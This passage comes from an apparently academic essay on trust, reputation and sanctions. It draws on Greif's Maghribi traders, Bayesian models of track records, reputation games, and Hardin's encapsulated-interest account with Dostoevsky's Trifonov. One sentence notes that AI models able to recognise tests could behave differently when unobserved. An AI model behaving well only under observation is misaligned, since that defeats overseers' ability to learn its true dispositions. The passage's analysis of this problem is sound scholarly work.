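Greif (2012) explains in *The Maghribi traders* why a merchant would keep to this agreement when he could gain by breaking it. Suppose everyone expects that a known cheat will find no other work within the group. The cheat then has less to lose than other agents do, so an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant is therefore better off hiring someone else, even if he feels no loyalty to the victim and fears no punishment for helping the cheat. He does not even need to think that the cheat has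 a worse character than other people, because all the agents in Greif's model have the same propensity to cheat.

As in Dasgupta's account, the outcome depends on what people expect. If the merchants expected only the victim's close associates to react, the others would have no reason to avoid the cheat, so he would have no reason to fear them.

Group punishment can deter an agent whom no single merchant could deter. Suppose an agent works for three merchants, and each one's future business is worth 10 to him after discounting. He can gain 15 by cheating any one of them. If all three would drop him for it, he would lose 30, so a one-half chance of detection is just enough to deter him. But if he cheats all three in the same season, he gains 45 and still loses only 30. Group punishment therefore protects the merchants only if he cannot cheat them all before one of them finds out.

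Edwards and Ogilvie, citing the economist Avinash Dixit, note that news also has to spread quickly and accurately. With the builder's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, if punishment begins after a delay of ten rounds, the chance of detection needed to keep him honest rises from 0.17 to 0.48, even if he behaves well in the meantime.

The evidence comes mostly from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. In one letter, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complains that people accuse him of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money and that his correspondents are ashamed to receive his letters. In a second, Khallūf ben Mūsā reports that he sold another merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the extra profit, though the law did not require it. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation.

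In 2008, Edwards and Ogilvie replied that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition existed. The traders had access to Jewish and Muslim courts, and often set up legal partnerships alongside their informal dealings. In the published version, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), they accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements. But they said that this web was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded, and that the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did. They also offered a different explanation for the shared pepper profit, that Khallūf wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership without complications.

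Edwards and Ogilvie had written that Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law. Greif replied that the word in the letter, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. Among 745 documents in the main collection, he found at most six court documents that might concern disputes between traders and their agents. About 15 per cent of the letters' content discusses how other traders behaved. He estimated that about 2 per cent of the traders' agents were Muslims, and argued that so small a share of outsiders would be surprising if group membership did not matter. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents.

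Greif seems to have the stronger argument about individual letters, and his counts make it hard to believe that traders routinely sued their agents. But the shortage of lawsuits can't settle how much the courts mattered, since lawsuits could be rare either because the courts deterred misconduct or because they were useless. Greif warns against judging an institution by how often people use it, and he also relies on evidence that the Jewish courts were slow and had few ways to compel people. He agrees that these courts helped reputation work by making misconduct public and helping to define it. Both sides accept that traders cared what a wider circle thought of them, but they disagree about whether that circle was a distinct group and whether its disapproval could have kept agents honest without the law.

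The letters are also consistent with ordinary honesty. Khallūf may have shared the profit because he thought it was fair. Greif assumes that all agents have the same propensity to cheat so that he can isolate the effect of sanctions. His model therefore can't be used to estimate how many agents would have behaved well without sanctions.

The group also sometimes punished the wrong person. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his business.

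The sanction also didn't always work. In one case, a trader sent his brother to Fustat with goods worth a very large sum, and the brother gave up trade to study with an alchemist. In another, from 1085, a trader complained that his partner had made a large profit trading with Byzantine merchants, then avoided him for years without sending accounts or money. Greif argues that his theory predicts cheating in exactly these cases, where it was unusually profitable. Dasgupta would also expect it of agents who were fairly honest but would cheat for a large enough gain.

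## What a track record can and cannot show

Like Khallūf when he shared the pepper profit, a builder who does good work may be honest or may want to protect his name. A householder who asks about his earlier jobs learns that he did good work in conditions other people observed, but she wants to know what he will do in those nobody has observed yet.

### Updating on good conduct

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The new odds that B is honest are the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is if he is honest, divided by how likely it is if he isn't.

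Suppose A starts with even odds that B is honest or an opportunist. An honest builder always does good work. An opportunist does good work in 90 per cent of the rounds she observes, and in the rest he tries something and she finds out. Each good round then multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After *n* good rounds in a row, the probability that B is honest is

*h* = 1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

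This is about 0.74 after 10 good rounds and 0.89 after 20.

Now she considers giving him a large job that she can't inspect and that no court or neighbour will hear about. An opportunist would certainly cheat on it, so the probability that B honours her trust is *h*. If she again stands to lose three times what she could gain, she needs *h* to be above 0.75. Ten good rounds leave *h* slightly below that, and eleven are enough.

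The answer depends heavily on how opportunists behave while she is watching.

| Opportunist's rate of good conduct when observed | *h* after 10 good rounds | *h* after 20 good rounds | Good rounds needed to pass 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | above 0.999 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 11 |
| 99% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 110 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | no number is enough |

The number of good rounds she needs also depends on how common she thinks honest builders are at the start. If she thinks only one builder in ten is honest, she needs 32 good rounds instead of 11, even when opportunists misbehave in a tenth of the rounds she sees.

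A single bad round does not prove that B is an opportunist, because honest builders also make mistakes. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the example of a creditor who does not receive a cheque on time. The debtor may have decided not to pay, she may have forgotten, or the cheque may have been lost in the post. In Schmidt's model, which allows for such errors, a debtor with a good history can survive a missed payment that would ruin one with a bad history.

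The same thing happens with the builder. Suppose honest builders do good work 99 per cent of the time. One bad job then divides the odds that he is honest by ten, which cancels the evidence from about 24 good jobs. If it follows 20 good jobs, *h* falls from 0.87 to 0.40, and A would need to see 16 more good jobs before she could give him the large one.

### Good conduct under sanctions

In the last row of the table, opportunists always behave well while A is watching, as they would under effective sanctions. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-in-six chance of detection is enough to keep an opportunist honest. A learns nothing about B's character from ten years of perfect roofs under that arrangement, because B would have done the same work whatever his character was.

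Reducing trust to known dispositions and credible sanctions creates a tension between the two. A learns about the other person's disposition mostly from his conduct, but the more effective her sanctions are, the less she can learn about his disposition that way.

A defender can reply that she doesn't need to know B's disposition while the sanctions last. That is right, and his good record is still useful because it suggests that he is competent and that the sanctions work. She has a problem only when conditions change, for example when she decides to leave the country or offers him a mansion to restore. She then needs to know *h*, which her records can't show because they come from years when honest builders and opportunists behaved alike.

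She could find out by briefly removing the sanctions. She would give B a job that he believes nobody will check, and then check it. If an opportunist would certainly cheat on such a job, one good result raises *h* from 0.5 to 1, which no number of supervised roofs could do. At the usual stakes she loses 10 on average from this test, since she is as likely to lose 30 as to gain 10. At a tenth of the stakes she loses only 1 on average.

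The test works only if B does not realise that it is a test, which also matters for AI models that can recognise tests. It also shows only how B responds to temptations of about that size. If a disposition is like a threshold of gain, as Dasgupta's remarks suggest, a builder who passes up 15 has shown that his threshold is above 15, but it might still be below 100.

### Building credit and spending it

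A builder who knows that customers look at his record has a reason to manage it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how an opportunist would do this, with a puzzle about a firm that has branches in many towns. In each town, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the firm can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. A price war in the first town might frighten off rivals in the others, but in the last town the firm has nobody left to frighten and so no reason to fight. By the same backward reasoning as with A's ten roofs, the firm never fights in any town.

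Kreps and Wilson added the assumption that rivals see a small chance that this firm likes price wars. An ordinary firm now has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it was ordinary. In their example, a rival who enters gains as much if the firm shares the market as he loses if it fights. Even if rivals think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm likes price wars, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

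The same reasoning can justify hiring B for the ten roofs. Suppose A always finds out after each job whether B did it properly, and stops hiring him if he didn't. With *n* roofs left, it is worth hiring him if *h*, the probability that he is honourable, is at least 0.75ⁿ. That is 0.75 for the last roof, but only 0.056 for the first of ten. An opportunist will usually do good work at first to get more jobs, including a late one on which he can cheat. So a 6 per cent chance that B is honourable is enough for A to hire him, although she would never hire a builder she knew was an opportunist. A little uncertainty about dispositions makes the loss of future business an effective sanction even when both sides know which job is the last.

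Reputation can work even without doubt about B. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that it can work when every rival knows the firm is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The theory also applies to punishers. A householder who would rather forgive a builder who cheated her may refuse to rehire him so that other builders think she is unforgiving.

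In the early rounds, though, rivals again learn nothing from a firm's record, because both kinds of firm would fight when many towns remain. Rivals learn something only near the end, when an ordinary firm sometimes gives in, so a firm that keeps fighting is more likely to be one that enjoys it.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can show he is reliable only through his actions. The agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or by doing useful work. The theory explains why people can keep up long relationships without binding contracts, and when an agent does best to exploit his reputation. An enemy may therefore act like a friend for years to get better opportunities later.

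A good record makes these opportunities larger. By Coleman's rule, a householder who puts *h* at 0.5 should risk no more than she stands to gain on a job with no sanctions. After 20 good rounds from a builder in the second row of the table, she can reasonably risk eight times what she stands to gain. If he is an opportunist, he should cheat on that job. She can limit the damage by keeping each job small compared with the business he would lose by cheating, but then she benefits less if he is honest.

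Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. A borrower met eight lenders one after another. Each lender saw what had happened in the earlier rounds and decided whether to lend. If the lender lent, the borrower then repaid or defaulted. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters set the payoffs so that some earned more by repaying. Lenders knew how common these borrowers were but not whether they were dealing with one.

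Schmidt gives the payoffs for the version in which 33 per cent of borrowers preferred to repay. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted, and earned 10 by not lending. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting, and 10 if he got no loan. An ordinary borrower will default in the last round, so a lender should lend then only if she is at least 79 per cent sure that her borrower prefers to repay. Working backward from the last round gives the following predictions for a borrower who has repaid every loan so far.

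| Round | Lender's probability that he prefers to repay | Chance that an ordinary borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0 |

Three repayments leave the lender's opinion unchanged. A later repayment counts for more, because more ordinary borrowers would have defaulted by then.

After many repetitions of the eight-round game, people played roughly as the theory predicts. Defaults became more common towards the end, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted. Lenders also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, although the theory predicts they never would. Camerer and Weigelt found that the extra repayment would make sense if lenders believed that another 17 per cent of borrowers would prefer to repay. They called this a "homemade"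 prior because people brought it with them instead of getting it from the experimenters.

Schmidt reports that the estimate was close to 17 per cent whether 0, 10 or 33 per cent of borrowers had the special payoffs. The agreement is striking, but each estimate came from a single round of play. When Schmidt fitted similar models to all the rounds, the size of the adjustment varied between designs.

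Schmidt also describes an experiment by Neral and Ochs that was less favourable to the theory. They reduced what ordinary borrowers earned by defaulting. The theory predicts, oddly, that borrowers will not change their behaviour and that lenders will lend less often. In the theory, lenders lend just often enough to leave borrowers undecided between repaying and defaulting, and less lending is enough when defaulting is less tempting. Both predictions were wrong, and a homemade prior can't explain why. So people do build reputations roughly as the theory predicts, but probably not by making these calculations.

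### Signs that an opportunist can copy

A might look for evidence other than past conduct, such as the builder's manner, his trade association membership or his home town. In *Trust as Type Detection*, Bacharach and Gambetta (2001) treat trust as a problem of telling types of people apart. According to Cook, in *Trust in Society*, they distinguish the primary problem of whether A can trust this person to do X from the secondary problem of whether she can trust the signs that he is trustworthy. Once people start to trust builders who wear a certain badge, opportunists have a reason to wear it too.

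Bayes' rule applies to a badge as it does to a good roof. If every honest builder wears the badge and A starts with even odds that a builder is honest, seeing the badge raises her probability that he is honest above 0.75, as long as fewer than a third of opportunists wear it.

A costly sign can keep opportunists away only if it costs them more than it costs honest people. In the one-round game, being trusted is worth 10 to an honest builder and 25 to an opportunist, because the opportunist will cheat. A badge that costs every builder 15 would therefore attract only opportunists. To separate the two types completely, it has to cost an honest builder less than 10 and an opportunist more than 25. An association might achieve this by requiring years of apprenticeship that only people who like the work can bear, or a deposit that it keeps if a member cheats. But if the deposit is what makes the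 badge believable, an opportunist can also pay it and then behave, so the badge tells A that the builder faces another sanction, not that he is honest.

*Signaling Games* (2007) compares three ways in which people try to be believed. Someone who displays her diplomas may leave some out, but we can usually assume that she did not forge the ones she shows. A celebrity endorsement costs the manufacturer money and may hurt the celebrity's reputation somewhat if the product is bad. Leaving a message for a friend takes almost no effort, and the person leaving it can say anything. The same is true of the builder's promise to mend the roof.

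A track record is also a sign, and an opportunist can copy it only by giving up what he would have gained from cheating. If he could have taken an extra 15 on each of ten roofs without consequences, doing all ten honestly cost him 150. If he expected to lose more than 15 each time he cheated, copying an honest builder cost him nothing, since he would have behaved anyway. This also explains why a record from well-supervised jobs is such weak evidence of disposition.

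*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) argues that how much copying A should expect depends on how much the people being fooled care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics want to succeed. Suppose A can check a badge for 2 and save herself a loss of 30 if it is false. If more than one badge in fifteen is false, she should check them all, which makes false badges unprofitable. If fewer are false, checking isn't worthwhile and more opportunists will buy false ones. The proportion therefore settles at about one in fifteen. If cheating becomes twice as profitable, she will have to check more often, but the proportion will stay the same. With moderately accurate detection, mimicry may be rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide.

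Cook notes that people may also treat a shared clan, home town or ethnicity as evidence of trustworthiness, because they think group membership and trustworthiness go together. A can easily observe membership, and it is sometimes hard to fake, but even a genuine member may be an opportunist.

### Dispositions that show

If A could see B's disposition directly, she would not need an informative record. The philosopher David Gauthier distinguished transparent people, whose dispositions others can see with certainty, from translucent people, whose dispositions others can judge only imperfectly. He thought real people are translucent, and that this can be enough for an honest disposition to benefit the person who has it. Robert Frank's model, in which honesty shows in some outward sign, depends on a similar idea. The sign could be a blush, for example, which most people can't control.

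The builder's payoffs determine how visible an honest disposition must be for honesty to be more profitable than opportunism. Suppose A pays in advance only if B looks honest to her. An honest builder looks honest with probability *x*, and an opportunist with probability *y*. In a single round with no sanctions, the honest builder can expect 10*x* and the opportunist 25*y*, so the honest builder earns more if *x* is more than 2.5 times *y*. If A recognises 80 per cent of honest builders, this means she must mistake fewer than 32 per cent of opportunists for honest builders. A needs slightly better accuracy to protect herself. If she initially thinks B is as likely to be honest as not, she should pay him when he looks honest only if *x* is more than three times *y*.

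Some evidence suggests that people can make such judgements. Cook reports that the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his collaborators found that people who trust others more are better at telling which partners will cooperate and which will defect. This counts against the common view that trusting people are gullible. It doesn't show that trusting people learn to judge others by dealing with them, since people who already judge others well can also trust more with less risk.

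The chapter *Täuschung und Vertrauen* ("Deception and Trust") objects that a single action usually supports only very doubtful conclusions about someone's character. It adds that models that assume reliable knowledge of character are better evidence of how valuable that knowledge would be than that anyone has it. This seems right about models that assume transparency, but Gauthier and Frank need less. Whether they are right depends on whether *x* is two or three times *y* for people who are trying to look honest, not just for people with no reason to pretend.

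Opportunists will try to look honest, and those who are good at it will gain the most from people who rely on appearances. Even a perfectly readable face might show only that B feels bad about cheating, not how much money would overcome that feeling. Still, visible dispositions would help the reduction a great deal. They would give A evidence that doesn't come from supervised conduct, and a defender of the explanatory claim could identify a disposition before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

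### Checking less often

Most people stop checking on someone after a while, even if the person's record doesn't prove much. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models what people gain and risk when they stop checking. The model was meant for customers who deal with chatbots and other software whose conduct is hard to check, but it applies to any repeated dealings.

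Two players meet for about 50 rounds. If both cooperate in a round, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. A player loses 0.25 each time they check what the other did. Some players always cooperate, some always cheat, and some play tit-for-tat, checking every round and copying the other player's last move. Trusting cooperators start with tit-for-tat, but once the partner has cooperated three times they check only one round in four. They return to tit-for-tat if they discover cheating. Other players cooperate until the partner starts to trust them and then cheat.

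Over 50 rounds with an honest partner, checking takes 12.5 from a tit-for-tat player's payoff and about 3.7 from a trusting cooperator's. But the trusting cooperator loses out when her partner has been waiting for her to relax before he cheats. If she checks one round in four, he can cheat for about four rounds before she finds out, and he ends up with about 11, compared with 50 if he had cooperated throughout. If she checks only one round in fifty, he can expect about 64, so betraying her becomes profitable.

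Han, Perret and Powers then let players imitate whichever strategies earned more. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when checking was fairly cheap but not free. When it was very expensive, players who always cheated took over. Checking worked best at a moderate frequency, because frequent checks wasted money and rare ones let cheats prosper. When checking was cheap and trusting players rarely did it, there was less cooperation than there would have been without any trusting strategies.

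The stakes and the length of the relationship mattered too. In relationships of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did well at moderate stakes but almost disappeared when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 1,000. Players who won trust and then cheated became by far the most common type. In longer relationships, trusting cooperators did well over a wider range of stakes, because many rounds of cooperation could make up for a few betrayals.

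A trusting cooperator protects herself against this kind of cheat by still checking occasionally and stopping cooperation when she finds something wrong. The first three rounds don't protect her, because he behaves perfectly in all of them. Han and colleagues assume that a check always reveals the truth, which favours the cooperator, since a real householder might miss rotten beams under the tiles. They also assume, in the cheat's favour, that he knows exactly when his partner begins to trust him. A real builder would have to guess when the householder had stopped looking closely, so she has a good reason not to tell him.

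## Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin described trust as encapsulated interest. He defined it on the first page of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. A trusts B because she thinks he values continuing their relationship and therefore has his own interest in taking her interests in the relevant matter seriously. As Hardin put it, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." On this account, when a householder trusts her builder to do good work without checking it, her reason is usually that he wants to go on working for her.

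A builder who hopes to mend another roof for the same client next year has his own reason to care about the state of her beams. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) describes the relationship as one in which both sides do things for each other. He adds that A only has to be quite sure that B values the relationship enough to want to keep it, and doesn't have to believe that he will never let her down.

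### What does not count

Suppose the builder lives in the other half of the householder's house, under the same roof. She can count on him to mend it well because he would get wet otherwise, but their interests merely coincide, and he is not taking hers into account. If she changed her mind and asked for slate instead of clay, a builder who wanted her future business would use slate, but this one would use whatever kept his own half dry.

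A man with a gun to his head will usually do as the gunman says, but nobody would call this trust. According to Hardin, this is because trust involves a real risk of default, which the gun almost removes. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats the example and likewise argues that the gunman is too certain of the hostage's interests for trust to be relevant. But certainty does not seem to rule out trust. After forty years of marriage, a woman may be more certain of her husband than any gunman is of his hostage, and it would be strange to conclude that she no longer trusts him. Hardin's own definition of trust gives a better explanation. The hostage does not value his relationship with the gunman and would end it at once if he could, so he has not encapsulated the gunman's interests.

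Threats are also a poor basis for reliance in practice. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, notes that they require guards, and that the victim has no reason to comply once she can resist or escape. Someone who acts well because another person trusts them has a reason that survives more changes of circumstance. The builder's reason is less durable than that but more durable than the victim's, because it lasts as long as he wants the householder's business.

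Dasgupta's four reasons for keeping an agreement include motives that Hardin's definition leaves out.

| Why the builder mends the roof properly | Dasgupta's reason | Encapsulated interest? |
|---|---|---|
| He wants her business next year | Mutual enforcement | Yes |
| She is his sister and he wants to stay close to her | Mutual affection | Yes |
| He is honourable, and she is about to emigrate | Pro-social disposition | No |
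| A court would make him pay for bad work | External enforcement | No |
| He lives under the same roof | None needed | No |

Affection and mutual enforcement only partly fit Hardin's definition of trust. If a brother would secretly mend his sister's roof even after a quarrel had ended all contact between them, he would not be doing it to preserve their relationship. A family that clears its stretch of an irrigation channel because the whole village would otherwise shame it is obeying a norm, which Hardin treats separately from trust.

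Dispositions therefore matter much less in Hardin's version of the reduction than in Dasgupta's. The main sanction is the loss of the relationship, and A mainly needs to know how much B wants to keep it. Hardin argues that if trustworthiness were a matter of character, then whenever you trusted someone I distrusted, one of us would have to be mistaken. Yet a builder may be careful with a woman who owns a street of houses and careless with a tourist, so she may be right to trust him and the tourist right to distrust him. The argument is weaker against Dasgupta, who allows that a person may be honourable towards his own clan and cheat outsiders.

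### Trifonov's last loan

Hardin opens his book with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant-colonel in a provincial town manages his battalion's money. For four years, he has lent it between his commander's inspections to a merchant called Trifonov, who trades with it at the fair and returns it with interest and a present. Then the officer's superiors order him to retire, and a new major arrives to replace him. This time Trifonov returns nothing. When the officer rushes to see him, Trifonov replies that he has never received any money from him, "and couldn't possibly have received any." The battalion is missing 4,500 roubles. The officer tries to shoot himself, but his daughter stops him.

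The officer could hardly sue, because the money was not his to lend. His only protection was Trifonov's wish for more loans. Dostoevsky does not say how much Trifonov earned from them, but we can work out how much would have made it worthwhile to return the money. After each fair, he could keep the 4,500 roubles or return them and borrow again. With a discount factor of 0.9 from one fair to the next, a profit of 500 roubles a fair, after the interest and the present, makes the future loans worth exactly 4,500. If he earned 750, they were worth 6,750, and he gained more by returning the money. The future loans were worth nothing to him once the officer lost his post and could no longer lend.

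Trifonov would have had reason to keep the money even if the officer's dismissal had been uncertain. At 750 roubles a fair, he does better to keep it as soon as he thinks the officer has less than a two-thirds chance of staying, so a rumour might have been enough to make him default.

On Hardin's account, the officer could trust Trifonov for four years but not at the end, although Trifonov's character need not have changed. Dmitri Karamazov, who tells the story, describes him as "a trustworthy person," and until the last fair Hardin could have agreed. The four years of repayments also fit Hardin's view that a reputation shows what someone stands to gain from behaving well in future. He thinks people are wrong to treat it as an estimate of character based on the past. By the last fair, Trifonov no longer stood to gain anything from behaving well.

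People often behave well in dealings they know are their last, which looks like evidence against the theory. Hardin's best reply is that few dealings are the last in every respect. Two people who have finished their business usually still have friends or colleagues in common, and either may need the other's good word. Hardin expects sudden withdrawal to be fairly rare among friends and in small communities, but a greater danger online, where the other person can vanish at any moment. The officer had no such protection, because few people seem to have known about the loans and his friends had all abandoned him when he fell from favour.

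The reply doesn't help when a dealing really is the last one. The theory then predicts that B will cheat if he can gain by it. Even the prospect of a continuing relationship may not be enough to keep B honest if the prize is large. Hardin asks who you would sell your house to if the buyer promised large monthly payments for twenty years and no court would enforce them.

### What the trustor could have known

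Was the officer foolish to make the last loan? Dmitri had learned from a friend's letter that the authorities were dissatisfied with him and that his enemies were preparing a surprise. But the officer's daughter thought that all was well, because a general had visited recently and found the accounts in order. If her father thought so too when he handed over the money, he had four years of repayments to go on and no particular reason to expect them to stop. (A man who lends out his battalion's money should perhaps allow for some chance of dismissal.)

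Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argues that we should judge such decisions by what the person making them knew. A street-level epistemology concerns what an ordinary person can reasonably believe and do, given what she has happened to learn. Many theories of trust begin instead with the objective risks and benefits, which the trustor may be unable to discover. By Hardin's standard, the officer's trust may have been reasonable even though it was mistaken.

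People often have poor evidence. Hardin remarks that most of us cannot fully judge the competence of our doctors and lawyers, and that his students often could not judge their teachers' competence, only how much the teachers moved or entertained them.

What people have learned also depends on whom they have met. Hardin suggests that bad experiences, especially early ones, may leave someone less able to trust, so that she misses opportunities. Suppose eight in ten builders do honest work, but a woman thinks only six in ten do because two have cheated her. With the payoffs used earlier, hiring is worthwhile only if the probability of honest work is above 0.75, so she never hires anyone. She isn't being unreasonable, given her experience, but she gives up an average gain of 2 on every roof and never discovers her mistake, because she would have to hire builders to find out how they behave.

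If trust depends on evidence in this way, A cannot simply decide to trust B. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Hardin holds that to trust someone just is to believe that he is trustworthy, and that only evidence can make this belief rational. Suppose a friend offers the householder 100 to trust the builder. She can take the money and pay the builder in advance, but the 100 is no evidence that he will do the work. The case resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of what the believer might gain.

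Hardin's account seems to rule out the therapeutic trust of parents who lend their teenage son the car hoping to make him more responsible. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* leaves room for it by comparing trust with fear. Fear fits dangerous things and trust fits trustworthy people, but whether an attitude fits its object is a separate question from whether someone is justified in having it. The parents might therefore be justified in trusting a son who isn't trustworthy yet. Hardin would have to say that they lend him the car without trusting him. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to the practical claim. The parents can count their son's possible improvement as part of what they stand to gain, so lending him the car can be worthwhile at a lower probability of good conduct.

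### A much stronger party

B may have little reason to value his relationship with A if he is much more powerful than she is. Suppose a farmer sells her milk to the only dairy in the valley, which buys from 500 farms. Replacing her would cost the dairy 1 a month, so with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping her is worth 9 to it. The dairy would gain by cheating her of anything more than 9, even if she was certain to notice and leave. In fact she has nowhere else to sell her milk, so she would probably stay, and then the dairy would gain from smaller frauds too. The dairy can trust her not to send watered milk, because she would lose the farm if she lost its business, but she can't trust the dairy in return.

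Farrell reports that the philosopher Lawrence Becker went further, arguing that trust of Hardin's kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Farrell thinks this is too simple. Having power over someone, or knowing their interests, often produces no trust, and even where power helps to produce trust, the two remain different. If a second dairy opened in the valley, for example, the farmer would have some power over the first one, which would now want to keep her, and she might come to trust it as a result. But she could also believe that a dairy wanted to keep her because its owner liked dealing with her, even if she had no power over the owner.

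Hardin can accept the farmer's case, since his account implies, correctly, that she should not trust the dairy. Cases in which strong people treat weak ones well are harder for him. Hardin discusses John Wanamaker, who owned a department store in Philadelphia when nearly all sellers left buyers to look out for themselves. Wanamaker advertised that he would take back anything he sold for a full refund. Hardin notes that a store's reputation matters far more to the store than to any customer.

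Yet he also says that in his own dealings with stores "trust is not an issue" and only competence matters. Wanamaker wanted his customers to come back, which sounds like encapsulated interest, but a large store would hardly miss any one of them. It values its reputation among all of them, so each customer depends on the others to react, as Greif's merchants did. The farmer would have the same protection if the other 499 farms were ready to stop deliveries when the dairy cheated her.

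### An employer with a bad reason

The philosopher Nancy Potter describes a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he fears legal sanctions. Many philosophers would call him predictable but not trustworthy. As McLeod explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin can agree, because the employer would dismiss the women if he easily could, so he does not value the relationship and has not encapsulated their interests.

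In McLeod's revised case, the employer wants the women to stay, mainly so that he can daydream about having sex with them, and he treats them well enough to keep them. On Hardin's account he counts as trustworthy, because he has encapsulated enough of their interests. McLeod thinks he surely is not trustworthy if the women have an interest in more than superficially good treatment. She suggests that Hardin may have described only reliability. This objection depends on whether such a man could betray the women or only disappoint them.

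Hardin's best reply begins with his formula that A trusts B to do X. The women can trust their employer to pay their wages and approve their holidays, because otherwise they would leave, but they can't trust him to respect them, because he only has to seem to respect them to keep them there. Hardin's definition covers only "the relevant matter," so it doesn't imply that the employer is trustworthy in everything.

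This deals with any interest the women have thought to specify, but they could not have specified this one. They would probably leave if they learned why he was so considerate, so his wish to keep them gives him a reason both to treat them well and to hide his motive. Anyone who values a relationship has a reason to do whatever keeps the other person in it, including deceiving them. So A needs to know whether B wants the relationship to continue, what he wants from it, and what he could hide from her.

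### Keeping faith for nothing

Suppose a dying woman asks a colleague to burn her diaries unread. Nobody else knows they exist, and she will not be there to thank him or find out whether he did it. He burns them. Their relationship is over, so he has no interest in preserving it.

Thomas Simpson argues against Hardin that many socially important forms of trustworthiness cannot be explained only by people pursuing their own interests in response to rewards and sanctions. He thinks moral character plausibly explains some of them. If he is right, Hardin's theory fails as a general version of the explanatory claim, though Dasgupta's, which includes honourable dispositions, may still hold.

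Hardin can reasonably reply that he never claimed to explain every case. He accepts that A can trust B because she knows that he is morally committed to keeping his agreements, or strongly committed to being a reliable person. Each of these reasons probably applies to some dealings, but he believes that encapsulated interest is far more common than either.

They therefore disagree partly about how often each motive operates, which is hard to measure. People may have both moral and self-interested reasons to cooperate when either would have been enough, as Hardin says of small societies. Only unusual cases like the diaries separate the two motives.

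Unusual cases can still matter a lot to the trustor. Simpson points out that trust is unstable when betrayal is attractive and has little downside for the other person, or when that person has a weak character, and he thinks such situations are hardly marginal. They include cases where the trusted person's interests no longer encapsulate the trustor's. Encapsulated interest can explain every repayment Trifonov made, and his default, but once the officer was dismissed, he needed a borrower with some other motive for repaying him.

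Simpson also considers an egoist, who cares about other people only so far as their welfare affects her own. She can see that trust is useful, because she gets more done by relying on others than by working alone. Simpson argues that an account of trust is inadequate if the egoist could endorse everything it counts as valuable in trust, since trusting relationships are one of the main ways people connect emotionally. Two complete egoists could trust each other on Hardin's account, and perhaps the officer and Trifonov did. Hardin could answer that he is trying to explain why people cooperate, not everything that makes trust worth having. This is a reasonable defence of his explanatory claim, but it concedes part of his conceptual claim.

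### Cooperation without trust

Encapsulated interest could not hold a large society together even if everyone's motives were as Hardin describes, because nobody can maintain valuable relationships with thousands of people. Hardin agrees with the philosopher David Hume that norms can be enough in a small society, where everyone watches everyone else, but that a large society needs a government to enforce agreements. Hume wrote that he would be "the cully of my integrity," meaning its dupe, if he alone restrained himself while everyone else did as they liked.

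Hardin finds cooperation in modern societies between close friends and relatives, in small communities with strong norms, in networks of people who exchange favours, and in dealings that institutions protect. He thinks encapsulated interest is fundamental only between close friends and relatives and in the exchange networks. Karen Cook, Hardin and Margaret Levi similarly conclude in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that institutions often make cooperation possible where people have no reason to encapsulate one another's interests.

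These institutions take many forms. Someone who needs a plumber and doesn't know one can look for a certificate from a professional body, or for a third party that guarantees the plumber's work. Hardin's most extreme example is the online game, in which huge numbers of anonymous players behave in an orderly way because the program limits their moves, so they need neither trust nor a sense of fairness to play.

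Dasgupta would say the plumber's customer now trusts the professional body instead of the plumber. Hardin can't easily say this, because the body may not know she exists, in which case it cannot value its relationship with her. Hardin took a similar view of citizens and the state in a later article, "Government without trust." Möllering (2013), in *Comment on Hardin, 'Government without trust'*, agreed that trust in government may be overrated but argued that calling it impossible or unnecessary was an overstatement. He also denied that confidence is a simple alternative to trust.

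This dispute is partly about words, but the customer's risk is the same however we describe it. If she pays the plumber because of his certificate, and the professional body never acts on complaints, she has made the same kind of mistake about the body that the officer made about Trifonov.

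## Whether reliance backed by sanctions is trust at all

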